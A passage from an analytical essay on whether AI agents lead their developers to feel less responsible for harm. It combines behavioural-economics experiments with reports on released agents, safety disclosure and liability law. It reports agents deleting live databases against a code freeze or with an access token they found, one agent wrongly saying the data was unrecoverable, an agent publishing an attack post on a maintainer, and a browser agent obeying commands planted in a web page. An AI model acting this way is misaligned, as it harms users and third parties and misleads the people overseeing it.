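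Codes of ethics also assign responsibility to programmers. McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, changes ethical decisions in software development. According to Vakkuri and colleagues, McNamara's team found that the code had very little impact and that developers hadn't changed how they worked. A code sets out general duties, and a developer who accepts them all may still not notice that a particular task raises an ethical question.

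### Imagining the people affected

Some researchers have therefore tried to make the potential victims more vivid. In *Machine learning for precision medicine* (2026), den Braven, Nichol and colleagues had 20 developers of health-care software work in groups of four on a 90-minute online exercise. The groups first planned a research project on why people with prediabetes develop diabetes, and then a tool to help a health system prevent it. They then planned the tool again while imagining that they were patients of that health system. The researchers said little about ethics and analysed the notes that participants wrote on a virtual whiteboard.

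| Task | Notes written | About social or ethical issues | About other people with an interest in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 153 | 3% | 4% |
| Tool for a health system | 138 | 7% | 16% |
| The same tool, for their own health system | 79 | 29% | 66% |

The developers could evidently think about these issues all along, but without a prompt they mostly wrote about data and how to frame the problem. In the last task, 10 of the 20 spoke about being affected themselves, compared with one in the first two tasks. One participant worried that thinking this way would be a conflict of interest, because what mattered to them personally could bias the model. A developer who imagines herself as the patient may protect people like herself and overlook everyone else.

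Every group did the tasks in the same order, so some of the change may not have come from imagining themselves as patients. By the third task, participants had already discussed the technical questions twice, and the only new information was that they were patients too, so they were likely to mention it. The project was also hypothetical, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone later worked differently. One participant said that after a couple of months of working with data they tend to forget the human side of a problem, so even a real effect might not last.

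The health-care developers imagined being affected but had no real stake in the outcome. This may matter, because having a real stake made Klockmann and colleagues' dictators fairer.

Volunteers for studies about responsible AI (RAI) may also care more about it than their colleagues do. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, looked for people who didn't. They spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and interviewing staff at a technology organisation with a responsible AI team. That team had produced templates, training and step-by-step instructions, which the data scientists largely ignored. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design form. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. One team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

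These data scientists had many of the tools that the university researchers wanted, but they didn't think the problem concerned them. Better tools won't help much if people see no reason to use them. The organisation also put client deadlines first, so a lack of time may have contributed. A completed form doesn't show whether someone feels responsible, because a person can fill it in without thinking about anyone who might get hurt.

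Nahar and colleagues then used a language model to write short stories about harms that a participant's own kind of system might cause. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. The stories had to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the participant's work. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and thought of about five times as many new categories of harm.

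Time spent is a more convincing measure than a stated intention, because people give up something to spend it. But time spent in a researcher's exercise doesn't delay a launch, and a longer list of harms doesn't make a product safer unless someone acts on it. Surprising stories might also draw attention to the wrong risks. An engineer who has just read about a bizarre chain of accidents could spend her two weeks preparing for something much less likely than a dull, familiar fraud such as a forged invoice.

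These attempts changed what developers said, noticed or spent time on, but the results don't include any decisions about real products. The clearest examples of such decisions come from the interviews. One developer steered a team away from predicting costs, and another slowed down his own program. No researcher had tried to make either developer feel more responsible.

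## What the record of released agents shows

Interviews and surveys mostly capture what developers say. Their released products offer evidence of what they did, such as which permissions they gave an agent, what testing they published and what they changed after it caused damage. This evidence doesn't show what developers felt, but if intermediaries make them careless, some of that carelessness should be visible in the products.

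### What companies publish about safety

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to pursue a broad goal with little supervision and change things outside the conversation. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and either popular or made by a major company. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five operated a web browser or a device, and 13 were platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own work.

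The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. They recorded "none found" when they found no information and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents. Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields.

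| What public documents describe | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A scheme for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

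A company can test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps because the results would help attackers or a customer's lawyer. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so they can't tell whether a company kept its safety results secret or neglected to test. Most companies also published little about how well their agents perform. They reported results on ability for nine agents and on safety for five, so part of the lack of safety information may just reflect a general habit of publishing little. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, found a similar lack of safety information, but the rules for including agents have changed too much to show a trend.

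The differences between types of agent are more informative. Safety information was missing from 44% of the entries for chat assistants, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms. Most business platforms run on another company's model and leave their customers to configure the agent, so their makers are between the model's developer and the customer. In interviews, engineers in that position often thought that someone before or after them should check for harm. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar "accountability diffusion where no single entity bears clear responsibility."

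But the chat assistants include products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have large safety teams and have made public promises about testing. Chinese developers also run their own models, yet only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains its own models, had public information in only one of its eight safety fields. Controlling more of the chain is evidently not enough to make a company disclose safety information.

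Default permissions and approval steps are more direct evidence of how developers act than published reports are. Four of the five browser agents ask the user before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The exception in Staufer and colleagues' case studies is Perplexity's Comet, which works on its own once a user has given it a task. They found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet, and security researchers showed in 2025 that it could follow commands planted in a web page's text. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but customers can let them run in the background without it.

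These companies seem to require approval where a mistake would obviously cost someone money, which looks more like a judgment about risk than indifference to harm. By this standard, the engineer who lets her agent pay any invoice under $5,000 without asking would be more permissive than most makers of browser agents.

### Three deletions

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, and nobody knows how many agents ran without causing damage, so the count can't show how common such damage is. Individual cases are more useful because the people involved explained what went wrong.

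In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The system lacked a safeguard separating the development database from the live one.

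Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company's agent had deleted the data and added, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit introduced automatic separation of the two databases and began work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Masad said the agent had deleted the data, but he still treated the failure as Replit's to fix. Such wording alone therefore doesn't show that a developer has displaced responsibility onto a machine.

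More companies were involved in April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane, its founder, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent came from Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and deleted the data through Railway, which hosted it. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token (a kind of password for programs) on the customer's machine. The token gave it access to everything in the customer's account. Railway delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion requests sent by a program took effect at once.

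The data would not have been lost without the broad token, the missing delay and the agent's mistake. On Engl's measure, anyone who could have prevented one of these is fully responsible, but each side emphasised what the others had done. Crane criticised Cursor, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it." Abdelwahab wrote at length about how agents misinterpret their tasks, but also admitted that Railway had not made it obvious which kind of token to choose, so the easiest choice gave more access than the job needed. Tom's Hardware wrote that his post appeared "to admit some culpability." Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

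Both agents produced something like a confession, which a die can't do. Replit's called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and the one at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken. Neither Lemkin nor Crane accepted the agent as the culprit, as a company might hope customers would. Lemkin called Replit a tool "with flaws like every tool" and asked how anyone could use it for real work if it ignored orders. Two angry founders are a tiny sample, but their reactions suggest that an agent's apology does little to protect its maker.

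Amazon attributed a December 2025 outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." Customers had lost access to a cloud service that shows them what they are spending. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that the outage lasted 13 hours, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment." According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected."

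Amazon could have blamed its AI agent, Kiro, but it blamed a person's mistake and defended the agent. That makes sense for a company with an agent to promote, and according to Gizmodo, Amazon had been pressing its own engineers to use Kiro instead of rival tools. Its explanation may also be partly true, since a person with the same permissions could have made the same error. But Amazon controls its engineers' permissions, so even "user error" leaves the fault within the company. Afterwards, Amazon treated the problem as more than a single engineer's carelessness by requiring a colleague's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

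### "You respond, dont ask me"

Companies' statements usually come from executives and press offices, but the person who ran an agent called MJ Rathbun described their own choices. They set it up with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through online accounts, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific programs. They chose its permissions and at least some of its instructions, so they count as a developer as well as a user.

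In February 2026, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long, and nobody had to approve it before it appeared.

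The operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces their statement. The operator wrote that they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and did not know why MJ Rathbun had "decided" to write it. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me." After it reported that people were angry about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional." They left it running for six days after the attack.

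The agent was already sending reports, and the operator told it to stop asking. This resembles the dictator-game players who did not click a free button to learn whether they were hurting someone. The operator had taken some precautions, such as running the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, but these protected the operator's data, not the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

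The operator may still have felt responsible, or may never have imagined that a program for fixing bugs would attack anyone. The agent was instructed not to back down, but its instructions didn't mention retaliation, and it could edit them. The operator, anonymous and criticised by strangers, also had good reason to play down their part. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved. If the operator did order it, the agent served mainly as cover, much as a random device let some dictators hide a selfish choice. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised to Shambaugh and called the project a "social experiment." Shambaugh thought the apology was half-hearted.

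### Why a company's words say little about feelings

Court filings contain some of the plainest attempts to blame users, but they are poor evidence of what anyone believes. The best-known example concerns a chatbot, not an agent. In November 2025, OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had talked with ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. In the filing, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse," "unforeseeable use" or "improper use" of ChatGPT. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of service. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it called his death a tragedy and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

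Defendants usually list every argument they might need, because they can lose the right to raise one they leave out. The five overlapping kinds of "use" and the "and/or" are typical of this, though many readers will find it callous to describe a teenager's death as the result of misuse. A lawyer who wrote that the company felt responsible would be giving the other side evidence. Some of OpenAI's engineers may have been distraught about Raine's death while its lawyers drafted the filing, and others may have agreed with every word. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, promises to treat such cases with care and to "respectfully make our case", which is compatible with both reactions.

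Accepting fault can be strategic too. Masad had one unhappy customer, who got his data back, and many potential customers wondering whether Replit would delete theirs. A refund and an admission of fault cost little. OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a death, where an admission could cost far more. The different responses therefore needn't reflect a difference in conscience.

Companies also assign responsibility before anything has gone wrong. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that small disclaimers, such as OpenAI's advice to check important information, shift verification onto users. They don't excuse users who behave badly, but they object that warnings draw attention away from the product's design. This criticism is fair when a warning replaces a safeguard, though a warning can also be true and useful.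 The article is commentary and doesn't measure whether companies that print more disclaimers test their products less.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

Displaced responsibility could explain the missing tests, the broad permissions and the blaming of users, but so could several ordinary causes. The table lists possible causes, none of which the companies have admitted.

| What companies do | Displaced responsibility | Competition and deadlines | Lack of test methods | Belief that the risk is small |
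|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish few safety tests | The model's maker must have tested it | Testing delays the launch, and rivals would study the results | Tests of a model can't cover every tool that customers will connect | The agent only edits sales records |
| Grant broad permissions | Customers should set their own limits | Customers prefer an agent that doesn't keep asking | Nobody can list in advance which actions need approval | Ordinary programs have had the same access for years |
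| Blame the user afterwards | The user really does seem to be the cause | Admitting a fault would hurt sales | The company can't establish why the agent acted as it did | Hardly anyone was affected |

In the engineer's rule, only the first of these explanations lowers *r*, the share of responsibility she feels. Competition and deadlines raise *g*, what she gains by releasing now. *H*, the harm she expects testing to prevent, is smaller if she has no good tests or thinks forged invoices are rare. She can be wrong about *H* without caring any less about her customers.

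After the deletions, Replit separated two databases, Railway extended a delay it already used on its website, and Amazon required a second person's review. These precautions were all familiar, so a lack of methods can't explain why they were missing. The companies may have expected somebody else to be careful, but they may equally have thought the danger too small to bother with, or never considered it. Railway built its programming interface for scripts that do exactly what an engineer has written, and Abdelwahab concedes that the assumptions behind it hold less well for agents.

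The quick repairs don't show that anyone began to feel more responsible either. After a deletion, a company knows that one can happen, which raises its estimate of *H*, and that people are watching, which raises *s*, the sanction it expects. A better test would compare the agents a company runs itself with similar ones it hands to customers. If the company gave its customers' agents looser permissions although the risk to outsiders was the same and customers hadn't asked for the looser settings, displaced responsibility would be a more convincing explanation.

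### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm whether or not anyone there feels responsible. California's AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes a description of the law as "a simple but powerful guardrail."

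The law does not make developers automatically liable. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that another person was partly at fault. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted." If a customer sued the engineer's company in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had chosen on its own to pay the forged invoice, but it could argue that the invoice would have fooled anyone or that the accounting firm should have switched off the broad permissions.

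AB 316's prohibition would not have affected the main public defences described above. Amazon insisted that the AI was not the cause, and OpenAI blamed the user. MJ Rathbun's operator came closest to the prohibited argument. AB 316 stops developers from shifting responsibility onto the machine in court, but they can still try to shift it onto other people. In the Zurich experiments, delegating the choice to a person protected dictators from punishment much better than leaving it to a die did. If courts react similarly, blaming other people will protect developers better than blaming the machine would have.

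The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter about that excuse. It counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person, but a court can reduce it if that person was also at fault. So a developer who tested carefully may still have to pay for a defect, which gives her a reason to prevent harm and not just to look careful.

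But under the directive, individuals can claim compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data that they did not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses. A company that lost its business records would probably get nothing under it, and the same is true of the engineer's customer who paid $5,000 to a thief. They would have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

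In most cases the company would pay, not the engineer who set the permissions. Her own *s* rises only if the company passes the pressure on to her, for instance by requiring tests before release or by reducing her bonus when a customer sues.

### Letting outsiders look

Some developers have made it harder for themselves to stay ignorant of the risks their agents pose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

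The companies also let METR read the models' unedited reasoning. METR published its findings and said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Inviting in people who may publish embarrassing findings is a real safety choice, and it is evidence against the idea that developers of autonomous systems prefer not to know what those systems do. It is also better evidence of felt responsibility than an apology, because the company gives up some control over what the public learns. The motive may still be commercial, since a company that expects regulation or wants to attract cautious customers can gain from outside scrutiny even if its staff feel no more responsible.

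The pilot also partly covered companies that outsiders were already examining. Staufer and colleagues found safety testing by outsiders for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The engineer builds on a model from a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, and she may reasonably trust it more if outsiders have examined it. But they won't have seen her permissions or her customers' invoices, so she still needs the two weeks of testing.

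## How well laboratory findings predict conduct at work

Experiments can isolate a cause, which the record of released products can't, but results from experiments with small sums of money may not carry over to ordinary life. Researchers have mostly tested this by checking whether people who cheat in an experiment also cheat outside it. Applying the findings to engineers depends on whether an intermediary that makes people less careful in an experiment would have the same effect at work, which is harder to check.

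### Witnesses in the laboratory and on the street

Psychologists have tested diffusion of responsibility among bystanders for more than fifty years. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of other people reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If half of lone witnesses would help, a reduction of that size means roughly 36% would help when others are present.

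The bystander effect was smaller when the bystanders were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. An engineer knows her colleagues, and nobody has told them to ignore problems, so the classic experiments probably overstate how much their presence would affect her.

Footage from real streets looks more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10%.

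This is compatible with the laboratory results, because a victim can be safer in a crowd even if each person in it is less likely to help. These conflicts had 16 bystanders on average, of whom fewer than four intervened. By the same arithmetic, the victim in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment would have had about an 85% chance of getting help with one, two or five witnesses, if the other witnesses had been real and everyone had acted independently at the observed rates.

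Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, followed individual bystanders in footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. They had expected people to be more likely to step in when the crowd was larger, but found the classic bystander effect. With about 27 more people present, the odds that any one person would step in were 72% lower, although somebody did so in 85% of the assaults. Diffusion of responsibility is one possible reason. Another is that three helpers are usually enough to calm a fight, so the others may have seen that they weren't needed.

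This offers the engineer limited reassurance, because other people can make up for one person's inaction only if they know something is wrong. Everyone in the street can see a fight, but the accounting firm can't see that she skipped her tests, and the company that trained the model may not know that her agent exists.

### Do laboratory cheats cheat elsewhere?

Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, compared passengers' conduct in a game with their conduct on public transport in Lyon. Recruiters approached people getting off trams and buses, and the passengers later rolled a die in private. Reporting one of its three colours paid €5, so about 33% would have reported that colour if everyone had been honest. It was reported by 46% of passengers with a valid ticket and 64% of those without one.

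*Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2015) describes an experiment in which 162 Swiss pupils tossed ten coins in private and were asked to keep only those that landed heads. Pupils who took all ten scored about half a standard deviation higher on their teachers' ratings of misconduct than those who took five. The ratings covered disruption, missing homework and absence, though the link with absence was not statistically significant in the raw data. Cohn and Maréchal also cite a study by Hanna and Wang in which Indian nurses who cheated more in a dice task were absent from work more often.

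The milk trade in Delhi is a closer match still, because sellers there choose a level of quality that customers can't check. In *Measuring Honesty and Explaining Adulteration in Naturally Occurring Markets* (Rustagi and Kroell, 2022), assistants posing as customers bought a litre of buffalo milk from each milkman, and a machine measured the added water. It averaged 18% and ranged from 4% to 37%. The milkmen also rolled a die 40 times and earned money for every point they reported. They didn't know that the die transmitted the true results by Bluetooth.

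Half of the milkmen exaggerated at least some of their die rolls. Milkmen who exaggerated about seven more rolls (one standard deviation) had, on average, just over three percentage points more water in their milk. Cheating on the die explained up to 19% of the variation in added water, more than anything else the researchers measured. The researchers don't claim to show what caused the watering, but they found the same pattern after allowing for costs, wealth, education and other differences between milkmen.

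How people play a die game can therefore help predict how they do business, but the link is usually weaker than in Delhi. In the Swiss schools, adding the number of coins to a model based on age, sex, schooling and test scores raised the share of misconduct it explained only from 31% to 33%. This means a company that used a coin game to pick its safety engineers would make many mistakes.

These studies also leave the main question open, because they compare honest people with dishonest ones. Köbis and colleagues cite all three to support their die-roll task, but the studies validated versions where people reported their own results. None of them tested whether someone who sets a machine's dial toward profit to earn a few cents would set a commercial product's goals the same way.

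More direct evidence comes from researchers who ran the same experiment in different settings. Armantier and Boly (2013) studied bribery in two laboratory experiments and one in the field, and found that changing the conditions had effects of similar direction and size in all three. Alm and colleagues (2015) found that students, other volunteers and actual taxpayers made similar decisions about evading tax, though Choo and colleagues found that students complied less. These studies give some reason to expect that an effect found in students will also appear in workers. But unlike bribery and tax evasion, which are plainly wrong, releasing an agent two weeks early may not feel wrong at all.

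Pooling many experiments gives a better idea of how reliable the laboratory effects are. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined hundreds of experiments on dishonesty. They found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies, and signs that journals favoured positive results. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled experiments on wilful ignorance, such as the hidden-payoff game. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and hiding it reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. Wilful ignorance is therefore one of the better-established effects in this literature, though its average size is less than half what Dana and colleagues first reported.

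Research on moral disengagement has studied employees directly, but with weaker methods. Employees typically rate how far they agree with statements that excuse wrongdoing, then report their own misconduct. Those who accept more excuses tend to report more misconduct, and meta-analyses such as Ogunfowora and colleagues (2022) confirm this. But someone who is frank about one will probably be frank about the other, which would create a correlation even if excuses had no influence on conduct. People may also misbehave first and find the excuse later. And a questionnaire about general attitudes can't show whether adding an automated intermediary would change them.

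### Whether the profession matters

An engineer at work is also aware of being an engineer, which might make her more or less careful. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether thinking about their jobs affected the honesty of 128 employees of a large international bank. The employees tossed coins in private and could earn money by reporting winning tosses. Beforehand, some answered questions about their jobs and others about everyday life. The everyday-life group reported 51.6% winning tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting, while the group asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. If nobody cheated to their own disadvantage, the second group misreported about 16% of their losing tosses. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect.

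Cohn, Maréchal and Noll found a similar pattern in a prison, where inmates cheated more after being reminded of their criminal identity. Reminders of crime did not make ordinary citizens more dishonest. This suggests that people sometimes adopt the standards they associate with a role, which would be worrying if developers associate their role with releasing software quickly.

But Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the bank experiment with bankers elsewhere and didn't reproduce the result. The original finding may have been due to chance, or it may have reflected the culture of one bank. Banks that agree to take part in research on dishonesty may also be more honest than other banks. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that bankers, let alone engineers, become less honest when they think about work.

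An engineer's conduct at work could depend more on the employer than on the profession. The firm may promote people who delay a release because of a failed test, or it may treat them as a nuisance. Experiments with students, or with engineers who take part outside work, can't capture this.

### Judging the decision or its result

Most participants in the experiments never have to explain themselves, while employees do. Psychologists distinguish *outcome accountability*, in which people answer for the results of a decision, from *process accountability*, in which they answer for how they made it. The engineer faces outcome accountability if her manager asks only whether customers lost money, and process accountability if he asks which attacks she tested and why she chose a limit of $5,000.

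Victims often judge people by results, as recipients in the Zurich experiment did when a dictator's die landed badly. Results are a poor guide to care when harm is rare, even though judging by them seems fair. Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of causing a serious loss in its first year, and testing reduces this to 2%. After a year, 90% of the engineers who skipped the tests have a clean record, and so do 98% of those who ran them. A manager who looks only at losses will reward most of the careless engineers, who also released their agents earlier.

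Judging people on how they decide avoids this problem, but it doesn't always make them think harder. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how they decide. People tend to give an audience what it wants if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

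A review held the week before launch by a manager who has already announced the date fails on almost every count. The engineer knows what the manager hopes to hear and has months of work to defend. The data scientists who filled in their responsible AI forms afterwards, to satisfy clients, were also accountable for a process, but the forms came too late to influence their decisions. A reviewer would probably have more influence by asking the engineer, before she builds the agent, how she plans to check whether it pays forged invoices.

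### The laboratory and the office compared

The table lists the main differences between a typical experiment and the engineer's release, and shows whether each should strengthen or weaken an intermediary's effect on carelessness.

| Feature | Typical experiment | The engineer's release | Likely change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A few cents or euros | Losses that could ruin a small firm | Weaker, if she recognises the danger |
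| Visible victims | An anonymous recipient, or someone nearby | Strangers she never meets | Stronger than with a victim nearby |
| Repetition | One session | Many releases over several years | Weaker, if she hears about the harm |
| Team review | None | Colleagues may check her work | Weaker or stronger |
| Records | Often none that identify a cheat | Settings, messages and test logs | Weaker, if they show a clear choice |
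| Distance in time | Minutes | Weeks or months | Stronger |
| Scale of harm | One or a few people | Thousands of customers | Weaker, but perhaps only slightly |
| Pay tied to release | Small gains from the selfish choice | A large bonus for releasing on time | Stronger |

The evidence that higher stakes make people more responsible comes mainly from studies of bystanders. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and the danger greater, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues' meta-analysis also found a weaker bystander effect in dangerous emergencies. They suggest that people recognise such emergencies faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and more willing to help.

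That explanation doesn't transfer easily to software, where a dangerous release looks just like a safe one. The street evidence is also less consistent than the laboratory evidence. The review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites footage in which the level of danger was unrelated to whether bystanders intervened. Higher stakes should therefore make the engineer more careful mainly if something, such as a failed test, makes the danger obvious to her.

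Not seeing the victims should make engineers' conduct worse, as it did for participants in Milgram's experiments. In the Copenhagen footage, the odds of intervening were about 20 times as high for bystanders who had a social tie to someone in the conflict as for strangers. Social ties made far more difference than the size of the crowd. However, players in dictator games don't usually know their recipients either. An engineer's distance from her victims is therefore a reason to expect worse conduct than in Milgram's laboratory, but not worse than in a dictator game.

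Repetition could teach an engineer to be careful, but only if she learns about the harm and faces consequences for it. Dictators in the Zurich game seem to have learned over ten rounds to avoid blame by delegating. The milkmen sold to the same people every day for years, and many still watered the milk. Their customers couldn't taste the difference and rarely switched to another seller. An engineer whose clients never trace a lost payment back to her agent is in much the same position, but unlike the milkmen, she doesn't know the extent of what she has done.

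Written records should make a developer more restrained than participants in most cheating experiments, who act in private. The passengers in Lyon also played a game in which they decided whether to buy tickets for an imaginary bus, and the researchers could see each person's choices. Passengers who had no ticket in real life but said they never dodged fares behaved as honestly as ticket holders in this game, although they had cheated with the die. Dai and colleagues conclude that fare dodgers who care about their image cheat less when someone can check. Köbis and colleagues write that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

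Yet Köbis and colleagues also knew every die roll and dial setting in their experiment, and most participants who used the dial cheated anyway. A record restrains people only if it would look bad to a reader. An instruction to "pay invoices that seem forged" would look terrible in an email, while "reduce interruptions for the client" looks like good service. If the firm wants its records to make engineers careful, it could require each engineer to write down what she has tested and what she has decided not to test.

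There is little direct evidence about distance in time. The Lyon experiment also included 35 people who had just paid a fine for travelling without a ticket, and 43% of them reported the best colour, compared with 64% of the other passengers who had no ticket. The recent penalty may have made them more honest, in which case a lawsuit two years after release would restrain the engineer less than an immediate one. But people who turn up to pay their fines may already be more honest than those who don't. The fined passengers also dodged the fare in the imaginary bus game about as often as the others, so if the fine did make them more honest, the effect didn't extend to that game.

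The experiments with mice and with future participants gave conflicting results on whether people's concern grows with the number affected, so it is unclear whether the scale of the harm would make a developer more careful.

A bonus for releasing on time gives a developer a stronger motive to find excuses. Exley's participants were quicker to dismiss a risky donation when they could have the money themselves. But some people turn down dishonest gains. Rustagi and Kroell estimate that watering down milk added about 8% to a dishonest milkman's monthly income, and honest milkmen went without this money even though they had almost no chance of being caught.

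### One decision or five

Colleagues who review an engineer's work could cancel out a small increase in carelessness or make it worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer leaves out a necessary precaution 10% of the time when handing work to a person and 15% of the time when using an automated agent. That five-point increase is modest compared with the effects in the experiments. Suppose also that a safe release needs five precautions, such as a spending limit, a test with forged invoices and a way to reverse payments, and that a thief can steal money if any one of them is missing.

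If she decides about each precaution independently, the chance that all five are in place is 0.9⁵ in the first case and 0.85⁵ in the second, so the chance that at least one is missing rises from 41% to 56%. The table shows how these figures change if a colleague has to check every precaution before release.

| Arrangement | Chance of a gap at a 10% omission rate | Chance of a gap at a 15% omission rate |
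|---|---|---|
| One precaution, no review | 10% | 15% |
| Five precautions, no review | 41% | 56% |
| Five precautions, reviewer catches 95% of omissions | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Five precautions, reviewer's catch rate falls from 95% to 60% | 2.5% | 27% |

With no review, a five-point change in each decision becomes a 15-point change in the product's safety. A good reviewer reduces that to about one point, and the difference between a person and a machine hardly matters. In the last row, the reviewer is also less careful because of the agent, perhaps assuming that the model's developer has already tested it. The risk then rises more than tenfold, mostly because of the reviewer rather than the engineer.

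Victims in the street footage were helped so often because one helper among many is enough. Here, harm needs only one omission, so it becomes more likely as more people are involved. Dictators in Dana and colleagues' experiment became more selfish in pairs, which is a reason to take the last row seriously, though Kirchkamp and Strobel's weaker result suggests that the row may be too pessimistic.

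The estimate also depends on the assumption that omissions are independent. An engineer who skips one precaution will probably skip others, and if the same people always left out every precaution, the chance of a gap would be only 10% or 15%, however many precautions there were. The modest correlations between cheating in games and misconduct elsewhere suggest that people are less consistent than that, so the chance probably lies between that figure and the one that assumes independence. A firm could narrow the range by counting how often its reviewers catch a missing precaution and checking whether the same engineers keep leaving them out. It could also occasionally remove a precaution on purpose, before release, to see whether the reviewer notices.
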